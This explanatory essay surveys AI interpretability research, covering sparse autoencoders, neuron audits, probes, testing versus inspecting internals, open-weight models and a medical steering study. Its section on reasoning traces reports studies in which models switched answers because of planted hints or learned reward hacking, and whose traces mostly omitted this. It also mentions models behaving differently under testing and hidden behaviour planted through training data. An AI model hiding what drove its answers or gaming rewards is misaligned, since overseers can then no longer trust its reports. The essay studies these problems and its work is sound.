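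Other traces showed less expected behaviour. Ameisen says that the model often selects words several tokens before it produces them, and Amodei gives the example of rhymes in a poem. But these examples come from the successful traces. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which reports them, Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight, by their own judgment, for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take attention as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one earlier word and ignored another. Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

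### What the reconstruction loses

A reconstruction $\hat{h}$ can look close to the original $h$ and still leave out information the model uses. Researchers can test this directly by running the model on $\hat{h}$ instead of $h$ and measuring how much worse it predicts the next token.

Bricken and colleagues tested the one-layer transformer with the feed-forward layer's output replaced by the autoencoder's version, and again with that output deleted. The replacement increased prediction loss by 21 percent as much as the deletion did, so the features preserved 79 percent of what the layer contributed. A much larger autoencoder with a weaker sparsity penalty reduced the 21 percent to 5.5 percent, but it had many more active features to interpret.

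In practical terms, larger models lose more accuracy when interpretable approximations replace their internal activations. In 2024 OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the autoencoder's reconstructions of its activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Anthropic's transcoders replace many layers at once, so errors build up. In an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original in about half of cases. The error nodes correct this for a single prompt, but only by adding back the part of the computation that nobody can interpret.

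Rudin's objection that a copy must sometimes be wrong therefore applies here too, and these figures give an idea of how often the copy is wrong. The autoencoder's omissions may not be random. If it drops the rare features involved in deceiving, a scan for deception is of little use. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that a large fraction of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

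### The comparison with simpler methods

Lost detail might not matter if the features were still the best available tool for some job. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the features did badly at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team compared them with a linear probe, one of the simplest methods in the field. To build a probe, a researcher collects hidden states from prompts labelled harmful or harmless and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups, without trying to work out what else the hidden states contain.

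In this test, the linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts it had not seen in training. Probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The opposite result was plausible, because a probe can rely on an incidental trait of its training examples, such as their tone, whereas a feature that really meant "harmful request" should also work on unfamiliar prompts. DeepMind's team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

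In the same period, sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering its text towards them. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated rap from Stanford about the field's troubles, has a verse complaining that training them is more art than science. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams who mapped the same model reported different features. This is more damaging than a poor test score, because Amodei's scan needs features that belong to the model and don't depend on who trained the autoencoder.

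DeepMind's test left out the most promising use of sparse autoencoders. They need no labels and might find something nobody thought to look for, whereas a researcher can build a probe for harmful intent only after deciding to look for it and collecting labelled examples. Still, the autoencoder lost to a weighted sum on a known problem, so the claim that it can find unknown ones needs separate evidence.

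In response, DeepMind's team now favours what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers pick a task with a measurable result, try the simplest method first and use a more complicated one only if it does better. Barez and colleagues contrast this with "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for a complete account of the mechanism. The pragmatic approach gives up part of what Amodei asked for, because a probe can flag a prompt as probably harmful without showing how the model processes it.

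Some of the newer methods translate hidden states directly into words. The oldest and simplest, the logit lens, takes a hidden state from a middle layer, applies the table that normally turns the final hidden state into token scores, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. On the Dallas prompt, a researcher might look for "Texas" among them. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about hidden states in ordinary sentences. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can put into words. Such methods are quicker to use than a dictionary of 30 million features. But a fluent sentence about a hidden state can be wrong, just as a label can, and these methods would miss any state that the model cannot put into words.

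### Whether the neurons needed untangling at all

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the assumption behind sparse autoencoders in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons make sense as they are. Cammarata had helped to produce that evidence as a co-author of a 2020 paper, which presented a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 as a standard case of mixed meanings because it responded to both cats and cars.

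Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects V shapes. Both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle come to a point. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. As with the entropy gauge, two apparently unrelated meanings turn out to be a single unfamiliar one. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata made clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

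In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training, each related to an earlier one, until the first and last seem to have nothing in common. Superposition instead predicts that a neuron's meanings are unrelated and share the neuron only because they rarely occur together.

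He supports this with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. As recently as January, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) described neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread in large language models in *NeuronScope*, and built a system of cooperating AI agents to explain them.

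If Cammarata is right, researchers could read the model's own neurons without any reconstruction loss. He also expects the work to get easier as it goes on, like a crossword, because each neuron understood narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. He therefore thinks that mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for a single vague concept such as "deception".

The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 90 percent is not comparable to the 1.7 percent from 2023 that news reports often set beside it. The older figure comes from an OpenAI project, which Cammarata worked on, to interpret the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and it counted only neurons whose automatically written labels passed a numerical test. The 90 percent comes from a different model. A fairer comparison uses Cammarata's newer result for GPT-2 XL, which finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of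 a random sample of 500 neurons. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all the uncertainty is about what counts as one main meaning.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but the definition too loose, and several of the examples still look mixed to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. A person who looks long enough for a common theme will usually find one. A stricter test would fix the description first and then have someone else use it to predict the neuron's activity on new text, including the weak activity that Cammarata's "one main job" allows for. Cammarata's essay has not been peer reviewed, and he calls it a working hypothesis, with a technical companion paper still to come.

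Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear meaning. A model's behaviour depends on neurons acting together, so neurons with harmless meanings can contribute to a harmful result. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, which makes about 47 billion possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

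## The case for testing and documenting models without reading their internals

Interpretability researchers have not yet explained all the internal workings of a large language model, but hospitals, banks and benefit offices have to decide now whether to use one. Some philosophers and lawyers think people are justified in relying on a model when they have good evidence that it works for a given purpose, whether or not anyone knows how it works. To provide that evidence, developers would test their models, publish the results and document exactly what they tested.

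### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use both because they have seen that patients benefit. Plausible explanations, by contrast, have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed they were wrong. London thinks accuracy should also come before explanation when hospitals choose models. Patients are harmed if a hospital picks a readable model that misses more tumours than a black box would.

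Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, examine what the comparison between medicine and machine learning supports. London describes medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", meaning that doctors often know that a treatment is associated with recovery without having a theory that predicts it or a mechanism they can observe. Machine learning models share these features. London and Jonathan Kimmelman had argued in 2015 that drugs alone are not therapeutic agents, because a drug helps only at certain doses, in certain patients and for certain outcomes. A good trial programme identifies those limits as well as supporting the drug's approval, and a doctor then judges whether a particular patient falls within them.

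Ratti and Zuchowski want a similar record for every model. It would describe the data and equipment behind the model, who can use it competently, how its developers measured performance and why they chose those measures, and which uses the evidence supports. A hospital could then compare its own patients, scanners and staff with the record. On this view, documentation is part of the evidence, because a test score means little to someone who doesn't know where it came from.

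### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a report on an interdisciplinary workshop, points out that AI systems change through software updates and retraining. Unlike a trial of aspirin, whose molecule stays the same, a trial of an AI system supports a claim about one version, which the developer may replace before the results appear.

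Accuracy can also fall even when the model doesn't change. Suppose a model learns to recognise COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell. If the virus mutates and fewer patients lose their sense of smell, the model starts to miss cases. Doctors could anticipate this if they knew which symptoms the model relied on, so some knowledge of the internals would help. Amodei's worry about deception has no counterpart in medicine either, because a drug doesn't behave differently when someone is testing it.

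Chatbots pose a further problem because people can type anything into them. Suppose testers sample $n$ conversations at random and find no dangerous answer. If the true rate of dangerous answers is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

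After 3,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer, the rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as one in a thousand. A service with a million daily conversations could then produce a thousand dangerous answers each day.

Even this limit assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of future ones. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue against taking this for granted with an open-ended chatbot, because what people type depends on their choices, the interface and the model's earlier replies. They think the assumption may be defensible for a narrower task with fixed users and inputs, such as summarising one hospital's discharge letters.

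Supporters of testing can reply that tests are repeatable. A developer can run thousands of prompts on each new version overnight, while a drug company cannot repeat a trial that quickly. According to the workshop report, researchers can also establish whether an AI system is effective without knowing its "active ingredient", although frequent changes to the system make the studies harder to design and interpret.

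This reply works well for automated tests of the model alone, but less well for questions about what happens when people use the model, which take much longer to answer. Mukundan and colleagues describe a preregistered study by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 participants worked through medical scenarios. Participants with a chatbot identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, and the two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. The models had done well when researchers tested them without users. Some participants gave incomplete information, the models misinterpreted some of what they received, and participants did not always follow relevant advice.

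In another experiment, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice. The students did better than the control group during practice but worse once they lost access. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided this harm. Both studies support testing over reading internals in one respect, because a complete account of the model's weights would not have shown how much students learn or what patients leave out.

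Researchers also have to measure the right outcome. A trial showing that generated summaries save doctors time wouldn't show that the summaries are safe. A summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" can save time and still misinform the doctor. If doctors correct a model's mistakes during a trial, the results support using the model with those doctors, but not using it on its own.

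In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity in medicine a problem to the extent that it stops results from carrying over to new cases or leads clinicians and machines to make worse decisions together. The comparison with drugs is also weakest on these points.

### Holding models to the standard for people

We let people make important decisions even though they often can't say exactly how they reached them. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post on the law firm's blog, gives the example of a loan officer who rejects a mortgage application. She may not know how much her view of the economy affected the decision, or why she doubted that the applicant's income from a side job would last. US law doesn't require her to know, but under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act the lender must give the applicant the specific reasons for the refusal, such as a low credit score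 or too much debt.

Debevoise distinguishes this "rationale explainability" from "model explainability", which would mean knowing how every factor combined to produce the result. Companies can also explain what data went into a decision, what steps people and software took, and what the model was designed to do. The firm concludes that, for most decisions involving generative AI, companies can already explain as much as we expect people to explain.

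The main weakness of this argument is the rationale. The firm says that a language model's account of its own answer is almost certainly inaccurate, yet its example of a CV-scoring tool assumes that the tool can identify the two factors that most affected the score. If the tool can't do this reliably, a rejected job applicant gets less of an explanation than the law would give a mortgage applicant. People also misreport their reasons, but a court can question a loan officer, and her bad habits affect only the applications she handles, while a bank may use one model for all of them.

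Models are easier to check than people in one respect. A bank can submit the same application a hundred times with a single fact changed and see whether the decision changes. It can't do this with a loan officer, who would remember the earlier versions. Judging both by their records may therefore justify requiring more tests of a model.

### Asking directly for reliability, fairness and recourse

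Maya Krishnan argued in a 2020 paper that many people who ask for interpretability actually want to know that a model is reliable, that it treats groups fairly, or that they can challenge its decisions (summarised in Pedeferri, 2021, *Against Interpretability*). If so, treating the lack of interpretability as the problem makes people overlook more direct solutions. A bank can check reliability on loans the model has never seen. It can check for discrimination by comparing error rates between groups or by changing only the name on an application. It can offer recourse by having a person reconsider rejected applications and by searching for the smallest change that would have led to approval.

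Much of the work of assessing a model's fairness has nothing to do with its internals. Suppose a bank's model gives every loan applicant either an 80 or a 20 percent chance of repaying, and these probabilities are correct in each of two groups of 100 people. In group A, 80 people receive the higher score, and in group B only 20 do. On average, 68 people in group A and 32 in group B would repay. Among those who would repay, the average score is 76 percent in group A but only 50 percent in group B. A given score means the same chance of repayment in either group, but the people who would repay look much riskier in group B. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that a model generally cannot satisfy both standards when the groups repay at different rates. The bank has to choose between them, and it can't settle that choice by reading the model's weights.

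Interpreting a prediction also requires evidence from outside the model. Mukundan and colleagues discuss a hiring model that accurately predicts how long people will stay in a job. An employer might take a low score as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, although people also leave jobs because of poor conditions or better offers. A fully readable model would show which facts lowered the score, but not whether those facts reflect the applicant's character.

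Krishnan's approach is less convincing for faults that nobody has thought to look for. In one well-known case, a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. London replies that the prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. He would restrict the model to decisions for which someone has validated it. This is sensible, but a hospital would still have to realise that these are different uses. That is much easier if staff can see "asthma" listed as a sign of low risk than if a tester has to think of checking it.

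### A readable layer between the model and the decision

Someone contesting a decision can also need more than a retest. A woman whose benefit claim is rejected, for example, needs to know which legal condition the office thinks she doesn't meet. Leonelli's Glassbox Framework, proposed in June 2026, would leave such assessments to a Bayesian network and is meant to give her that information.

The network's diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects the probabilities of another. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its "parents", the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete situation:

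$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

In Leonelli's example, employment, income, residency and contribution record all point to eligibility. Employment also points to income, since people without a job rarely have a regular wage.

A language model reads an imaginary claimant's file and reports with high confidence that he is unemployed. It also reports, with low confidence, that he seems to have a regular income. The network gives this combination a low probability and flags the income reading. The system then asks the language model to look again, this time only at evidence of income such as bank statements, employers' references and freelance contracts. On the second reading it finds no regular income. The network now calculates these probabilities:

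| Variable | Finding | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Unemployed | 0.91 |
| Residency | Resident | 0.97 |
| Contribution record | 18 months | 0.88 |
| Income | None received | 0.83 |
| Outcome | Eligible | 0.87 |

The claimant can dispute a single row, and a critic can check whether the rows are consistent, which neither could do if a chatbot replied only "probably eligible". If the law required all four conditions, the probability of eligibility could not exceed that of the least likely condition, which is 0.83. The table gives 0.87, so either some people can qualify in this network without meeting every condition or the illustrative numbers are inconsistent.

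The language model's reading of the file remains opaque. To limit the damage from mistakes, Leonelli would have the network treat each reading as evidence that shifts a probability, never as fact. Suppose the network starts with a 10 percent probability that an unemployed claimant has a regular income, and a bank transfer triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9. The probability rises to 25 percent. If the network had treated the reading as fact, the probability would have risen to 100 percent.

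However, nobody knows how to get that factor of three from a language model in a principled way. The model assigns probabilities to tokens, but the network needs a measure of how strongly a passage supports a claim about income. Leonelli also warns that a language model may systematically miss the phrases that indicate a condition, and that the network's structure would not reveal this. Experts could misread the law when they draw the diagram, and the office might trust the error more because it comes with a tidy record. The language model that puts the result into words could also introduce mistakes.

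Leonelli's design has not been built yet, so there is no evidence on whether it would make fewer wrong decisions than a caseworker or a language model alone. Anyone who builds it will have to test it in the ordinary way.

### What publishing everything can establish

Some developers publish much more than test results. In *Can Open Be Too Open?* (October 2026), Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich ask how much this helps people who want to trust a model. They distinguish three things a developer can publish: the weights, the training data, and the pipeline, which is the code and documentation for preparing the data and for training and evaluating the model.

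| What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|
| None of the three | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini 3 |
| Weights | Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 |
| Weights and data | Zamba2 |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) |
| Weights, data and pipeline | OLMo, Pythia, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |

They call the models in the last row "fully transparent", including some whose developers withhold a small part of the data. Like gpt-oss-120b, these models are still black boxes.

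Supporters of open models often compare them with open-source software. A programmer who doesn't trust a published program can rebuild it from its source code and, if the developer has made the build reproducible, check that the two files match bit for bit. Users of a language model can't do the same. Retraining a large model costs far more than most of them could pay, and even an exact repetition would almost certainly produce different weights, partly because computers round numbers. A computer that keeps four digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, because it rounds each sum down. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. Processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order on each run, and the resulting small differences build up during training.

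Users therefore have to take the developer's word that the published data and code produced the published weights. A dishonest developer could publish clean data and train on something else. Researchers have proposed several ways to check. In attested training, special hardware runs the training code and signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users must then trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the developer, and so far researchers have shown the method to work only for small models and for further training of existing models. Another method lets outsiders verify a full training run, but they need a lot of computing power to do it, and it has worked only for models with about a billion weights.

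Even with a guaranteed match, reading what the developer published would reveal less than reading source code does. Programmers write code so that other people can review it, and a reviewer can usually tell what a line does in the program. Reviewers can't connect a model's weights to its behaviour in this way, and the training data is too large for anyone to inspect thoroughly. Someone who planted hidden behaviour through the training data would therefore have a good chance of escaping notice.

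Openness also creates security risks. People who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards or keep using a flawed version after its developer has released a better one. Developers can fix most software by changing a few lines, but they have no quick, dependable way to repair a model. Zingg and colleagues think this currently helps attackers more than defenders, though they call for research to measure the extra risk. Developers who release their data also risk lawsuits over any private or copyrighted text in it.

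Zingg and colleagues do not conclude that closed models are always better. People who run a model on their own computers can adapt it to a specialist field or a neglected language, and nobody can cut off their access. Access to a closed model can end suddenly, as it did when the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Several companies can also host the same open model, which tends to lower its price.

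Openness also makes testing more informative. A developer that serves a closed model over the internet can change it after outsiders have tested it, but people with the weights can test the exact model they use. If they also have the training data, they can search it for the test questions to check whether the model was trained on the answers. A government auditor with access to everything could run these checks and still approve data and code that were not used to make the final model.

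## Whether explanations are true of the model and help to correct it

Tests can show that a model makes mistakes, but they rarely show what causes them. People who want readable models and people who want to explain existing ones both hope to find the cause and fix it. That only works if the explanation is faithful, meaning it identifies what produced the output.

### Checking an explanation by changing the model

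Researchers can check an explanation by changing what it names and seeing whether the output changes to match. In the kettle example, the table of concept scores implies that setting "heat" to zero will lower the score of "stove" by 0.9. Someone with access to the model can make that change, run the model again and measure the drop. Madsen and colleagues write the condition as

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

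where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the score of token $y$, $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the explanation predicts, and $\xi$ is the largest error the researcher will accept. If the score of "stove" fell by only 0.2, the prediction would be off by 0.7.

They also require the model to have been trained on this kind of change. Suppose a researcher measures how much the word "kettle" matters by replacing its numbers with zeros. If the model was never trained on words made of zeros, its output may be odd for that reason alone. Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in masked words, so a researcher can replace "kettle" with a mask and get a more meaningful result.

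Guide Labs stands to benefit from this definition because its own model passes by design on the step from concept values to scores. Other methods can pass too, though a pass covers only the changes that someone has tried. Anthropic's trace of the Dallas prompt passed a version of the test when researchers swapped in the California features and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

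A probe can detect information with perfect accuracy even if the model doesn't use it. For example, a hidden state might include a number that is 1 for French text and 0 for English text, which the next layer multiplies by zero. A probe could identify the language from that number every time, but setting the number to zero would never change the output.

Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes recovered linguistic information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings, even though training had put no such information there. Researchers can guard against such misleading results by deleting the information a probe found and checking whether the model's output changes. Madsen and colleagues think such precautions prevent some false discoveries but still don't establish that a model uses the information it contains. Barez and colleagues also urge caution in drawing conclusions from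 the mere presence of information in a network.

For a probe that only flags harmful prompts, such as DeepMind's, it doesn't matter much whether the model uses the same information as the probe, as long as the probe classifies the prompts correctly. It does matter when someone tries to change the model's behavior using the probe's direction.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even when an explanation passes a test, other explanations may pass it equally well. For example, suppose a small network receives two digits, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It might check that at least one digit is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it might check separately for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1". Both procedures give the right output for all four possible inputs, so nobody can tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

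To test whether a network follows a proposed procedure, a researcher runs the network on two different inputs and copies some internal values from one run into the other. The copied values are the ones thought to represent an intermediate step in the procedure, such as "at least one digit is 1". If the procedure is right, the output should change as the procedure predicts. A procedure that predicts the output correctly after every such swap has an interchange accuracy of 1.

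Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that the evidence did not single out one explanation of a network, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Several procedures could reach an accuracy of 1 on the same network, and a single procedure could match several sets of internal values equally well. They also found multiple circuits, or parts of a network, that reproduced its behaviour without error, and more than one valid interpretation of a given circuit.

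How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two explanations predict the same effect for every change an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. They may still disagree about a change that nobody has tried, and someone who asks why a bank refused them a loan could get two incompatible answers, both with perfect test results. The problem is worse for sparse autoencoders. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues in which random autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests, including one of editing the model's behaviour.

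Madsen and colleagues respond by fixing the list of concepts, and how their contributions add up, before training. Explanations of every model trained this way then use the same list of concepts. Two such models could still rely on different concepts from the list to reach the same answer, just as the FICO models relied on different variables.

### What reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning trace seems like the easiest explanation to get, since the model writes it anyway. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such traces by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving the supposed answer. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, and a complete trace would mention the hint.

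*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, in 39 percent. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief. Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score through a shortcut its developers didn't intend. When training made models use the hints more, their traces mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

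Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question produced 10,276 switches. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these switches. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with gpt-oss-120b at 84.9 percent. The number of weights active for each token explained very little of the difference.

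These figures look much better than Anthropic's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Young got 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Young's own results also change with the judge. In a second method, Young searched each trace for telltale phrases such as "professor said" and sent only the traces without a match to a panel of three language models.

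| Planted hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

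The hint that gives a professor's opinion shows why the methods disagree. A trace passes the phrase search if it mentions the professor at all. Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so a trace that notes the professor's view but argues for the same answer on other grounds could fail. Both measures are sensible, but only Sonnet 4's stricter test comes close to measuring faithfulness. A model may also switch answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. Its trace would then be right to leave the hint out, but neither method allows for this.

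How often models are found to acknowledge the hints also depends on whether people check the traces or the final answers. In a rougher keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to this kind of experiment, argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also uses a Stanford professor's opinion as its hint, and tests three small models. A hint favouring option C, for example, could prompt a model to reconsider that option, and the trace could then give the considerations that really led the model to choose it. Such a trace would be incomplete but not false. However, a reader who wants to know why the model chose a wrong answer would still be missing the main reason.

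A more direct check is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Young describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting Claude models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same whatever the trace contains, the model isn't using the trace. The results varied considerably between tasks.

Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that traces can help people catch dangerous behaviour even if they don't mirror the computation exactly. The table gives some support for this, since models most often acknowledged the hints that were most like cheating. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. The reward-hacking result is evidence against their argument, and it is more worrying because the models had learned that behaviour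 in training.

### An attempt to correct medical errors

A faithful explanation should at least help engineers to correct a model. Basu, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026). They gave two language models 400 short medical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. Doctors had judged that 144 cases did and 256 didn't.

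The two models were Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model from Alibaba. Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35 percent) and Qwen detected 65 (45 percent). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's hidden states separated hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. Given a random case of each kind, it scored the hazardous one higher 98.2 percent of the time.

Basu and colleagues then tried to use this apparent knowledge to improve the models' answers. In Steerling-8B, they changed the values of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they increased the sparse autoencoder features that were most active in hazardous cases. They also calculated Qwen's average hidden state for the hazards it had detected and for those it had missed, and added the difference to its hidden state while it wrote. They did this at two neighbouring layers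 under two names, activation patching and truthfulness steering.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Steerling-8B** (doctor-written cases only) | | |
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to high but normal values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | | |
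| Autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing concepts in Steerling-8B did more harm than good, and Basu and colleagues found no significant difference between changing hazard concepts and changing random ones. Setting hazard concepts to zero "corrected" 17 missed hazards, when it should have made the model miss more. This suggests that almost any disturbance would have flipped some answers.

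At best, steering raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at the same strength. At half the strength, a random direction made the results worse. The 144 cases were all hazards, so the result doesn't show whether the stronger steering also made Qwen raise more false alarms on harmless cases.

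### How much the medical study shows

Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen "knows" about hazards it doesn't report, and they put the gap at 53 percentage points. They get this figure by subtracting a detection rate from a ranking score, but the two measure different things. A fairer comparison is accuracy across all 400 cases, which was 96 percent for the probe and 70 percent for Qwen's replies.

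Some of that gap may come from the data. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme. The doctor's cases contained 132 of the 144 hazards, and the real messages contained 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe could get 320 of the 400 cases right, more than Qwen did, just by recognising which half each came from. The probe also did nearly as well at the earliest layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine words, scoring 0.96. It may be picking up vocabulary and writing style, which would be another case of information that the model contains but does not need.

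The way the study scored replies matters even more. A program looked for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed replies like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45 to 73 percent, a gain of 40 hazards, compared with 15 from the best steering. This roughly halved the gap between the probe's score and Qwen's detection rate. Evidence from testing models, rather than examining their internals, also depends on choices like this.

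The autoencoder result is hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues had to train their own autoencoder on about 63,000 tokens from the same 400 cases, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is not very sparse. Strengthening the features, even to double their original level, changed no answers. The researchers think later layers compensated, but a fault in the procedure would give the same result.

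The results for Steerling-8B have a serious problem, because Basu and colleagues tested the base model that Guide Labs published on 23 February 2026. A base model continues text and hasn't been trained to follow instructions, as Nguyen (2026) notes about this one in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, yet they instructed it to act as a triage assistant. It flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the harmless cases, which is close to guessing, so there was little good judgement for any concept to strengthen. The March results don't cover the instruction-tuned version that now runs Guide Labs' *Introducing Clarity* platform, launched in June.

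The model's 33,732 named concepts cover many subjects besides medicine, although Basu and colleagues describe them as medical. Madsen and colleagues drew them from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. Basu and colleagues also found that 99.92 percent of concept values were below 0.01, and took this as a sign that the concepts hardly affect the output. But the other 0.08 percent amounts to about 27 active concepts per case, which doesn't seem few for a short medical message.

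A more damaging result is that the hazard concepts had nearly the same average value in the cases Steerling-8B detected (0.053) as in those it missed (0.051). If the named concepts barely differ between right and wrong answers, changing them is unlikely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. This need not contradict Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which reports that over 84 percent of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. That figure includes about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned by itself, and these may account for most of the contribution here.

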